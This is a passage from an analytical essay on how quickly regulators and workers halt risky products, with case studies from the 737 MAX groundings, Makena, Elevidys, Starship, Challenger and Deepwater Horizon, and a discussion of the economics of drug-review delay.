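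On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The airline grounded its other MAX 9s that night. The next day, before anyone knew why the panel had come off, the FAA grounded about 171 planes with the same kind of panel. Investigators reported a month later that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing.

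In 2024 the FAA grounded the planes before it could explain the failure, and let each one fly again only after an inspection. Its experience in 2019 may have made it more cautious. The decision was also easier this time, because a hole in the side of a plane was clear evidence of a fault and mechanics could check the other planes in hours. Airlines began flying them again after three weeks. Boeing paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million in initial compensation, a tiny fraction of the cost of the first grounding.

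### Makena, sold for four years after its trial failed

*Accelerated approval*, the early-evidence route that the FDA offered for elamipretide, dates from 1992 and covers drugs for serious conditions. The company first shows that the drug affects an early indicator that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, a cancer drug might shrink tumours, which could predict that patients will live longer. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial*, usually while the drug is on sale. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

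Makena was an injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because fewer women who took it in a trial gave birth before 37 weeks. The length of the pregnancy was the early indicator, and the benefit to babies' health still had to be confirmed.

The confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, did not reproduce the effect that had justified Makena's approval. On March 8, 2019, the manufacturer announced that 11.0% of women on Makena and 11.5% of those on placebo had given birth before 35 weeks, according to Wayne State University's *Chair highlights press release of AMAG PHARMACEUTICALS Announcement of TOP-LINE Results*. Babies in the Makena group were no healthier than those in the placebo group, so the trial also failed to confirm the drug's benefit.

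Later that year an advisory committee voted 9 to 7 to withdraw the drug, according to PolicyLab. The FDA's drug centre did not formally propose withdrawal until October 5, 2020, nineteen months after the announcement. The manufacturer, which Covis Pharma soon bought, asked for a hearing. The FDA agreed in August 2021 and held the hearing in October 2022.

At the hearing, Covis argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States, and did not cancel out the first. A drug can help one group and not another, so the FDA's scientists looked for a group of women in whom Makena worked, but found none (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*). The committee voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena to be effective.

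Covis then offered to withdraw the drug but wanted 21 weeks to wind down sales, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. The FDA refused to wait and ended the approval on April 6, 2023. The decision also covered eight generic versions, according to an FDA notice (2023).

Makena earned $387 million in 2017, before it faced generic competition, RAPS reports. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, spent about $362 million on Makena and its generics from 2019 through 2021, according to Center for Evidence-based Policy's *Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate (Makena) for Reducing the Risk of Preterm Birth* (2025). At least 66,000 Medicaid patients had a claim for the drug in those years. Private insurers also kept covering it without restrictions, according to Citeline's *Makena's Reimbursement Coverage Remained Unchanged After Confirmatory Trial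 Failure*. No other approved drug reduced the risk of another early birth, which made it harder for doctors and insurers to give up Makena.

### Other accelerated approvals, and the 2022 reform

Makena is unusual. When a confirmatory trial fails, the FDA has largely relied on the manufacturer to withdraw the drug voluntarily, and many do, RAPS notes. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that the FDA's drug centre granted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 through 2021, and that 13% of them have ended in withdrawal. Half of those withdrawals came after January 2021, so the FDA or the companies seem to have become more willing to act.

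The best data are on cancer drugs. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tracked 166 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval through 2022. By August 2024, 102 had won full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years, but that includes the years spent running the trial, so it is a poor measure of how fast anyone acted once the results were in. A cancer drug that loses one use can stay on sale for others, so its manufacturer often has less to lose than Makena's did.

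Delay is more common before the results arrive. A company whose drug is selling well has little reason to hurry a trial that could end those sales. In May 2022, 104 of the 278 approvals still had an unfinished confirmatory trial, and 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date.

In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval. The law also requires companies to report their progress every six months and clarifies the withdrawal procedure, according to HCPLive. Tibau and colleagues found that cancer drugs whose confirmatory trial was already running at approval took a median of 3.0 years to reach a final outcome, compared with 6.0 years for the rest. Companies may start trials earlier for drugs they expect to succeed, though, so the early start may not explain the whole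 difference.

The reform did not apply to Makena, because the FDA had already proposed withdrawal. Requiring an early start to the confirmatory trial wouldn't have helped, since Makena's began in November 2009, before the approval, and still took almost nine years. A faster withdrawal procedure could have saved time, because two and a half years passed between the FDA's proposal and its final decision.

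### Elevidys and a request that the company refused

Elevidys is a one-time gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. It costs $3.2 million per patient and earned its maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, about $820 million in 2024. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in June 2023 for children aged four and five who could still walk. A year later the agency extended the approval to older patients and those who could not walk, even though a large trial had missed its main goal. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled the agency's reviewers both times.

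On March 18, 2025, Sarepta reported that a teenager had died of acute liver failure after treatment. On June 15, it reported a second death. Neither patient could walk, and Sarepta voluntarily stopped shipping the drug for such patients. In July, news emerged that a man had also died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which uses the same virus to deliver the gene.

On July 18, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company refused the same day, saying its data showed no new safety problem in patients who could walk. Three days later it agreed to pause shipments from the evening of July 22. On July 28, the FDA said Sarepta could resume shipments for patients who could walk.

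Families of boys with Duchenne wanted the drug back, and conservative commentators attacked Vinay Prasad, who had replaced Marks. Prasad left the FDA on July 29 and returned less than two weeks later. The timing suggests that the agency may have given way to pressure, but there was also a medical case for the partial reversal. Both patients known to have died from Elevidys had been unable to walk, and the FDA concluded that the drug had not caused the death of a boy in Brazil who could walk.

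In November 2025 the FDA settled on a similar restriction. It removed patients who cannot walk from Elevidys's approved use, added a boxed warning about liver failure, and required a further safety study. The drug stayed on sale for patients aged four and over who can walk.

The FDA can suspend the licence of a biological product that endangers health, but the company can contest the suspension. Asking the company to halt sales voluntarily avoids that dispute and can work faster. It also leaves the decision to the company, at least for a few days, and Sarepta used those days to argue its case in public.

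### A launch without clearance

A regulator's power to halt a product also depends on the company obeying. On December 9, 2020, SpaceX launched a prototype of its Starship rocket from Texas without the clearance that its FAA licence required. The FAA was concerned that if the rocket exploded, the blast wave could injure people some distance away. It had refused SpaceX's request for a waiver to exceed the limit on risk to the public. The rocket exploded on landing, but nobody was hurt.

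The FAA then required an investigation and stopped any testing at the site that could endanger the public until it had approved SpaceX's changes. The next prototype flew on February 2, 2021, 55 days after the first. The FAA did not fine SpaceX for the December flight.

The prototype was not earning money, so the pressure came from the development schedule. A delay of several weeks is a real penalty for a company in a hurry. But waiting for clearance might also have delayed SpaceX, so the penalty may have given it little reason to comply.

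### What fast halts have in common

The number of days depends heavily on what counts as the first warning. The table starts from the first public sign of the problem that led to the halt, and also gives a later starting point where that changes the number substantially.

| Product | First warning | Halt | Days | From a later point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-9 | Panel blows out, January 5, 2024 | FAA grounds planes, January 6, 2024 | 1 | – |
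| Elevidys | First death reported, March 18, 2025 | Sarepta pauses all shipments, July 22, 2025 | 126 | 4 days after the FDA's request |
| Boeing 737 MAX | First crash, October 29, 2018 | FAA grounds fleet, March 13, 2019 | 135 | 3 days after the second crash |
| Davis-Besse | NRC writes to operators, August 3, 2001 | Plant shuts on the agreed date, February 16, 2002 | 197 | 87 days after the draft order went to the commissioners |
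| Makena | Confirmatory trial fails, March 8, 2019 | FDA withdraws approval, April 6, 2023 | 1,490 | 913 days after the FDA proposed withdrawal |
| Starship prototype | FAA refuses a waiver, December 2020 | None before launch | – | Next flight 55 days after the launch |

Regulators seem to halt a product faster after visible deaths, but deaths are neither necessary nor always enough. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after its second crash, but had not grounded it after the first, which killed 189 people. It acted fastest in 2024, after a failure that killed nobody. In the quick cases, anyone could see the failure and connect it to the product. Makena's main harm was that tens of thousands of women got injections that didn't work, and no individual patient could have known that.

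Clear legal power also helps regulators halt products. The FAA can ground a plane by emergency order and hear objections afterwards, while the FDA had to offer Makena's manufacturer a hearing first. But the NRC had the power to act and a finished order that its lawyers had cleared, and it still didn't issue the order. Governments can also act quickly using powers they hold for other purposes, as the United States did when it put export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

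The 2019 grounding is the only one of these cases in which foreign regulators acted first. They probably made the FAA's position harder to defend, but Bahrami's account suggests that the new evidence was decisive. One case can't show how much pressure from foreign regulators usually matters.

The burden of proof explains more, but only when considered together with whether the product stays in use during the dispute. In 2024, the planes stayed on the ground until inspections showed they were safe, whereas in March 2019 they flew until the FAA had evidence that they were not. Makena's manufacturer had to prove that the drug worked and failed to do so, but the drug stayed on sale throughout the dispute. A company whose product stays on sale gains from delay, whoever has the burden of proof.

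These cases probably make regulators look slower than they are, because inspectors general and congressional committees investigate halts that went wrong, and few people write long reports about those that went smoothly. Ten of the 12 reactors most at risk in 2001 met the NRC's deadline without an order, though some had already planned to be shut down by then. By August 2025, manufacturers had withdrawn 31 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs in the United States, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, mostly without a public fight.

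## Do people inside a company use their power to stop?

Employees and contractors often stop small jobs, but they find it much harder when a stop would be expensive. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, a contractor's engineers advised against the launch, and their own managers overruled them. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, any worker could stop the job over a safety concern, but nobody did.

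### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber-like O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, made the boosters.

NASA had already finished its formal readiness review. The review began with written certificates from the contractors and passed up through three levels of NASA management. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no mention of the O-ring problem in the paperwork for this flight. But anyone could still raise a new concern before launch.

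On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for launch time in Florida was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any previous shuttle flight had been at 53°F (12°C). On that flight, a year earlier, more soot had leaked past the first ring than ever before. The engineers feared that cold rings would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

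In a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. But Hardy said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation.

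Thiokol's team asked for five minutes off the call and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

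Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his team could not because its data were weak. Soot had leaked past a ring even on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger. NASA had two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, but neither used a real joint. Nobody could prove that the joint would fail or that it would hold, so the decision depended on which side had to prove its case.

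The officials with the final say never heard about the argument. Mulloy spoke to the shuttle programme manager late that night about bad weather in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the O-rings because he considered the matter settled at his own level. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known, though hindsight may have influenced his answer.

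The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging and "to accommodate a major customer". Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider.

### Did the managers knowingly take a chance?

*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how the sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the launch as a case of misconduct, until the archives convinced her that the launch was a mistake. After O-ring damage in 1985, for example, Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on later flights and then waived it six times in a row. To the commission, this looked like ignoring a safety rule. But Vaughan found that under NASA's rules a constraint required an extra review rather than a halt, and a waiver was a signed record of an exception granted after that review.

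Vaughan argues that NASA and Thiokol gradually got used to O-ring damage. Each time a shuttle came back with eroded O-rings, engineers treated it as a warning, analysed it and decided that the risk was acceptable. The next flight returned safely, and the decision became a precedent. She calls this the *normalization of deviance*. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the earlier risk assessments.

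Vaughan also found a bias in the commission's evidence. Fifteen working engineers were on the call, but the commission took public testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch. This made the dispute seem more like a conflict between good engineers and bad managers than it was.

Her account explains well how experienced people could approve the launch without thinking they were gambling. It is a less convincing defence of the rules they followed, since the manager responsible for the boosters could both impose a constraint and waive it. Boisjoly complained to her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because he had seen the same history as his colleagues and still objected.

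The two accounts also overlap. Like Vaughan, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described, in its chapter on the history of the joint, how managers came to treat the fault as an acceptable risk. Vaughan accepts that cost and schedule pressure shaped what people at NASA regarded as normal. If she is right that the managers believed the launch was safe, threatening to punish rule-breakers would not have stopped them.

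### Deepwater Horizon

BP was paying Transocean about $533,000 a day to lease the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. In its code of conduct, BP called for work to stop over any safety concern and promised not to tolerate retaliation against anyone who stopped work in good faith. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas escaped from the well and exploded, killing 11 people.

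That afternoon and evening, the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. In a *negative pressure test*, the crew releases the pressure in the well and checks whether it builds up again. If it does, something is leaking in. The pressure built up again three times, finally reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch. The *Chief Counsel’s Report* (2011) of the national commission on the spill gives the fullest account of the test.

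According to BP's witnesses, a Transocean supervisor named Jason Anderson blamed a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up pressed down on a rubber seal and raised the reading below. Every industry expert the commission's lawyers asked said no such effect exists. Anderson died in the explosion, and Transocean disputes the BP witnesses' account.

Donald Vidrine, one of BP's two managers on the Deepwater Horizon rig, insisted on another test through a different pipe. Nothing flowed from that pipe for 30 minutes, and the group decided the well had passed, although the first pipe still showed a pressure of 1,400 psi. Both pipes led into the same well, so their readings should have matched. The second pipe may have been clogged, possibly by leftover material that BP had pumped into the well to avoid disposing of it as hazardous waste.

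Vidrine talked about the 1,400 reading for so long that the crew found it funny. But as far as the investigators could tell, nobody asked BP's engineers on shore for advice. When one of the engineers phoned about an hour after the test, Vidrine said there had been a problem but they had resolved it.

The commission's lawyers thought the group had assumed the cement was sound, then kept testing and explaining until the results seemed to fit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) also points to confirmation bias. BP had given the crew no written criteria for passing or failing the test. Robert Kaluza, the other BP manager, said, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails." The right to stop work did little good because the people who held it had convinced themselves there was no danger.

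The influence of money is harder to judge. The well was at least 38 days behind schedule and had cost more than $142 million, against a plan of $96 million. The *Chief Counsel’s Report* lists nine decisions that increased the risk when a safer option was available. Seven of them saved time, but that proportion means little because the list was chosen to illustrate risky decisions that might have saved time. Nearly all the witnesses denied feeling unusual pressure, but the report considers it reasonable to infer that the overruns affected decisions, perhaps unconsciously.

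An hour of delay cost BP about $22,000 at the rig's daily rate, so repeating the test properly would have been cheap. Accepting that the cement had failed would have cost much more, because BP would have had to repair it.

BP's incentives also favoured speed. It evaluated the Macondo team on how quickly they drilled, but relied heavily on recorded injuries to measure safety, and these are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. Three days before the explosion, John Guide, who managed the rig's operations, emailed his boss, David Sims, that last-minute changes were causing chaos. He also asked, "What is my authority?" Sims replied that he was about to leave for dance practice and that they had to try to stay positive. Sims later said he had taken the message as temporary frustration, and Guide's other emails that day support this. Even so, a manager who is unsure what he is allowed to decide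 is poorly placed to stop a job.

### How often do people stop work?

It is hard to find good figures on how often workers use stop-work authority and what happens to them afterwards. In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) found that decisions to stop were common, but that they were about how to do the work rather than about preventing accidents. Procedures rarely led to a stop. People are usually encouraged to stop through assertiveness training and policies that give them the authority, but an earlier focus-group study cited in the paper suggests that these methods may miss the most common influences on the decision.

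People often pause to work out how to do a job, but most everyday stops presumably cause little delay or expense, so they don't show that people would hold up a shuttle launch.

Some workers also ask for help when they stop. In National Academies proceedings on offshore safety, one speaker complained that workers who see a problem tend to stop and call someone in the office. He blamed a lack of confidence, but such a call might have saved the Deepwater Horizon.

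Fear of retaliation seems widespread. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation if they stopped a job. Some of Boeing's delegated examiners similarly feared reporting undue pressure. These surveys don't measure how often employers retaliate.

Internal stops sometimes hold even when they are expensive. According to Vaughan, the booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier brought about a two-month launch delay. She doesn't say how much it cost, but two months was a serious loss for an agency that was trying to fly more often to protect its budget. Shorter delays were routine. NASA had postponed Challenger's last launch three times and the previous shuttle launch seven times.

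Pfizer also abandoned torcetrapib, its $800 million cholesterol drug. The data monitoring committee that prompted the decision had an advantage over Thiokol's engineers because it could compare deaths among patients who took the drug with deaths among those who didn't.

### What helps an internal stop to hold

The evidence is strongest for making the people who want to proceed prove that it is safe. Lund and Boisjoly both described how, on the night before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof had shifted to those who wanted to stop. It shifted similarly before regulators dropped the Davis-Besse shutdown order. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* also notes that the engineers had too little data to persuade NASA that flying was unsafe. These are only a handful of cases, though, and Lund was explaining his own reversal after seven people had died. The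 rule can also delay a launch that would have been safe, so Mulloy's complaint about waiting until April was fair if the joint could have worked below 53°F.

Setting the conditions for a stop in advance should help too, because people then don't have to agree under pressure on what counts as danger. When Challenger launched, NASA had no minimum temperature for the booster joint, and the launch director said he would have obeyed one. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the investigating commission's lawyers recommended written pass and fail criteria for negative pressure tests.

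But triggers are easy to weaken. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued that the booster was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. The weather in the recovery area did exceed a launch limit that night, but that limit was only advisory and the programme manager went ahead. A trigger probably needs precise wording and a rule that the person responsible for the schedule cannot waive it alone.

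The evidence for a separate reporting line is more mixed. It might have carried the engineers' objections past Mulloy and his boss to the officials who could stop the launch. Yet none of NASA's several safety organisations had stopped it from flying with damaged O-rings. Vaughan explains that these organisations depended on the engineers to tell them which problems were serious. The trial committee at Pfizer was independent and also saw the results itself. A reporting line without its own access to the evidence is likely to do much less.

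The evidence that protection from retaliation leads to more stops is the weakest of the four. BP promised such protection, but the people on the rig had convinced themselves that the well was safe. Thiokol's engineers did speak up, but lost the argument. Protection is still worth having, because accident investigators can easily miss a worker who saw a danger but was too frightened to mention it.

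## How long should a review last, when delay also does harm?

Anything that makes it easier to stop a dangerous product also makes it easier to delay a good one. A review should therefore continue only while another month of it is likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes. Economists, patients and doctors have argued since the 1960s that drug reviews often last longer than that.

### Two kinds of mistake

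A regulator can err by approving a product that is harmful or useless (a Type I error) or by withholding one that works (a Type II error). With a fixed amount of evidence, it can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. More evidence reduces both, but it takes time to collect, and patients meanwhile go without any drug that works.

People harmed by a bad drug can often point to the cause, but when a good drug arrives late, nobody can tell which of the patients who died waiting it would have saved. FDA officials had good reason to conclude that waiting was safer for them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s, said that Congress had held too many hearings criticising drug approvals to count, but that the agency could not find one about its failure to approve a drug (quoted in Seidman, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*).

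Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, shows how strongly people react to visible victims. The FDA had kept it off the US market, but its maker gave doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for loosely supervised testing, and ten American babies were born with defects as a result. The scandal helped lead Congress to pass a much stricter drug law in 1962.

### What the 1962 law cost

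The new law required companies to show that a drug worked, not only that it was safe. It also ended the rule that let a company sell a drug if the FDA had not rejected it in time. The average approval time rose from about seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to rough figures in Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas's *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*.

Peltzman (1973) made the best-known case against the law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Companies had introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 without the law, so he blamed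 the law for the entire drop.

Losing those drugs would not matter if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors misled by exaggerated advertising would learn from experience and stop prescribing useless drugs, so those drugs would lose market share. But drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 held about 8.3% of their markets after both one year and four years. He concluded that the law had little waste to prevent.

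Peltzman estimated that having fewer new drugs cost buyers $300 million to $400 million a year in *consumer surplus*, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Weaker price competition cost them about another $50 million. On pessimistic assumptions about the old drugs, the law saved $100 million to $150 million that people would have wasted on ineffective ones, but Peltzman thought the real saving was less than half of that. Overall, he compared the law to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

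The main weakness of this estimate is that it treats everything the model could not explain as an effect of the law. Grabowski and colleagues pointed out that thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law, that researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries, and that better science had made safety tests more expensive. They compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They estimated that regulation raised the cost of a new US drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. This accounts for more than a third of the total increase, so the law slowed innovation substantially, but probably not by as much as Peltzman thought.

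Peltzman's own data also suggest that the law kept out bad drugs more often than good ones. Using reviews by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The difference is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, and he deliberately made the categories broad.

The article does not estimate the law's effect on safety. Peltzman tried to in a separate study, but Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters the law would prevent.

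### The drug lag and AIDS

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs that reached the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971. He found that the United States was well behind, a delay critics called the "drug lag". He concluded that Britain had gained more from the extra drugs than it had lost from their side effects.

The FDA told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that Americans were not missing any important drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman calls this close to a tautology, because the FDA normally counted a drug as known to be safe and effective only if the evidence was good enough for approval. The agency had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one sceptical official could block them. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau retracted the earlier denials of a lag.

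Still, patients don't necessarily lose out when a drug sold abroad is unavailable at home. Practolol was one of the two British heart drugs that Peltzman mentioned to the subcommittee. Its manufacturer withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s after they damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens.

In the 1980s, the AIDS epidemic drew attention to the people harmed by delay. Patients were young and dying, and most had no effective treatment. They were also organised, and in October 1988 more than a thousand activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency gave some patients access before approval, and in 1992 it introduced accelerated approval.

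In September 1986, researchers stopped the main trial of AZT, the first AIDS drug, ahead of schedule after 19 patients on placebo had died and only one on the drug. Waiting for the planned end would have led to more deaths. In 1990 the FDA extended its approval of AZT to people with HIV who had no symptoms, again on early results. But the larger European Concorde trial later found that people who started AZT immediately lived no longer than those who waited until they were ill.

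### What faster reviews gained

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, tried to weigh the benefits of faster review against the harm from unsafe drugs under the user-fee laws behind the FDA's review deadlines. They estimated in money how much patients and companies gained from getting drugs to market sooner, then converted that gain into life-years. A working-paper version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), put the gain at the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years and the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than about 56,000.

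Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, give similar results in dollars. They estimate that faster reviews brought gains of $18 billion to $31 billion, with a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. On these figures, faster reviews were worthwhile even at the lowest gain and the highest cost.

Philipson and colleagues called the 56,000 an "extreme upper bound" because they attributed every later withdrawal to the user-fee laws and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. But they counted deaths using voluntary reports to the FDA, which miss most side effects.

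The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx, a painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004, had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those people died and each lost about 16 years of life, even the lower figure implies more than 600,000 lost life-years, about twice the highest estimate of what faster reviews gained. A senior FDA official objected that these deaths came from a mathematical model, and the FDA might also have approved Vioxx under a slower system. Even so, the net total of life-years gained and lost is weak evidence for either side if one drug can reverse it.

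### How strict the test should be

The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. Drug trials normally use a threshold of 2.5%, so a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which threshold would minimise the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. It was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which makes the usual test much too strict, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which makes it slightly too lenient.

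Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the calculation in an earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*. They set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, the average harm from medical side effects on a scale where death is 1. The harm of rejecting a drug that works is the full severity of the disease for each patient. A bigger trial makes both errors rarer, but each additional participant delays a working drug for everyone. The best design is the trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected harm.

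| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The general point is convincing, but the exact thresholds are not. In the model, a drug that works removes the whole burden of the disease. A real cancer drug may add only a few months of life, so the model usually overstates the harm of rejecting a drug.

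The model also assumes that half of the drugs in these trials work. If so, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed at the 27.9% threshold would be ineffective. If only one drug in ten worked, the figure would be about 72%, although the method would then yield a stricter threshold.

The FDA has begun to consider this approach. Its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, says that some trials might set their criteria by weighing the seriousness of the disease, the other treatments available and the consequences of each error. For conventional trials, 2.5% remains the norm.

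### A simple rule for waiting

The same reasoning gives a rule for how long to review any product. Wait another month if

p × q × H > (1 − p) × b

where

- p is the chance that the product is harmful
- q is the chance that a month's review would reveal the harm
- H is the harm if the product goes on sale with the problem undetected
- b is the benefit that a good product would provide each month.

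The left side is the expected harm that another month would prevent, and the right side is the expected benefit that people would lose by waiting. If p is 0.05, q is 0.3, H is 10,000 and b is 100, the left side is 150 and the right side is 95, so society should wait.

The company may see it differently. If it would bear only a fifth of the harm and loses 100 for each month that it keeps a good product off the market, it releases, because its share of the expected harm is 30 and its expected loss from waiting is 95. Waiting is in its own interest only if it would bear more than about 63% of the harm. The company can therefore agree with the regulator about every probability and still release too early, without being reckless or dishonest.

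A month that reveals no problem also makes the product look safer, so the case for waiting gets weaker. If q stays at 0.3, society should wait two months and then release:

| Month | Chance the product is harmful | Expected harm prevented | Expected benefit lost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 150 | 95 | Wait |
| 2 | 3.6% | 107 | 96 | Wait |
| 3 | 2.5% | 75 | 97 | Release |

Real reviews rarely produce evidence this steadily. If a trial will report in month six, each month before then may look like a waste even though waiting the full six months is worthwhile. Reviewers then have to compare the benefits and harms of waiting over the whole period.

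The rule also takes H as given, but H depends on what happens after release. If a regulator can detect a problem and halt the product within days, H is much smaller than if the product stays on sale for years, as Makena did. But some harm, such as a birth defect, is permanent however quickly the regulator acts.

The benefit b varies just as much. It is small for a drug that resembles ten others and enormous for a vaccine in a pandemic. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

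The rule leaves out the cost of the review and the chance that the review rejects a good product. It also ignores products that companies never develop because they expect a long wait, which were a large part of the loss Peltzman described. And it adds everyone's gains and losses together, although the patients who need a drug now may not be the ones it would injure later. Finally, someone has to estimate p, and the company, which usually knows the most about the product, has a reason to make p look small.

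### Who decides when to stop looking

Regulators don't simply apply such a rule either, because they have their own interests. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, modelled the approval decision in articles from 2002 and 2004. In his model, the regulator watches evidence about a product accumulate and chooses when to approve it. Approval is hard to undo, and a bad approval damages the regulator's reputation, so the regulator has reason to wait and learn more. But waiting also brings complaints from patients and companies. The regulator approves the product once it looks safe enough that learning more is no longer worth the complaints.

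The model predicts faster approval where patients can complain effectively. Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with wealthier patient groups and more media coverage. Patients with an equally serious but obscure disease may wait longer for no medical reason.

Deadlines give the regulator a stronger reason to avoid delay. Carpenter and colleagues note that a budget cut for lateness is certain and quick, while damage to a regulator's reputation from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. A regulator that used to wait too long could therefore start to decide too early.

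*Research and the Approval Process* (Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for the research and gains from approval whether or not the product is good. If the company decides when to stop the research, it stops as soon as the evidence is good enough to persuade the regulator. If the regulator decides, it may keep asking for more evidence because the company is paying, and the company may abandon a good product before the evidence can show that it is good.

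The ideal is to stop at the point a single decision-maker would choose if it bore the costs and benefits of both the company and the regulator. Henry and Ottaviani find that giving the company control comes closer to this ideal when research is expensive enough. However, they count only those two parties, so the result holds for society only if the regulator's interests match the public's.

### When a gate helps companies

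A release gate can also be good for the companies that have to pass it. Suppose half of all new products are worth $100 to a buyer and the other half are worth nothing. A good one costs $60 to make. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $50, so companies can't sell good products at a profit. If a review costs $10 per product and keeps out the worthless ones, buyers will pay up to $100, and a company can earn up to $30 on each good product.

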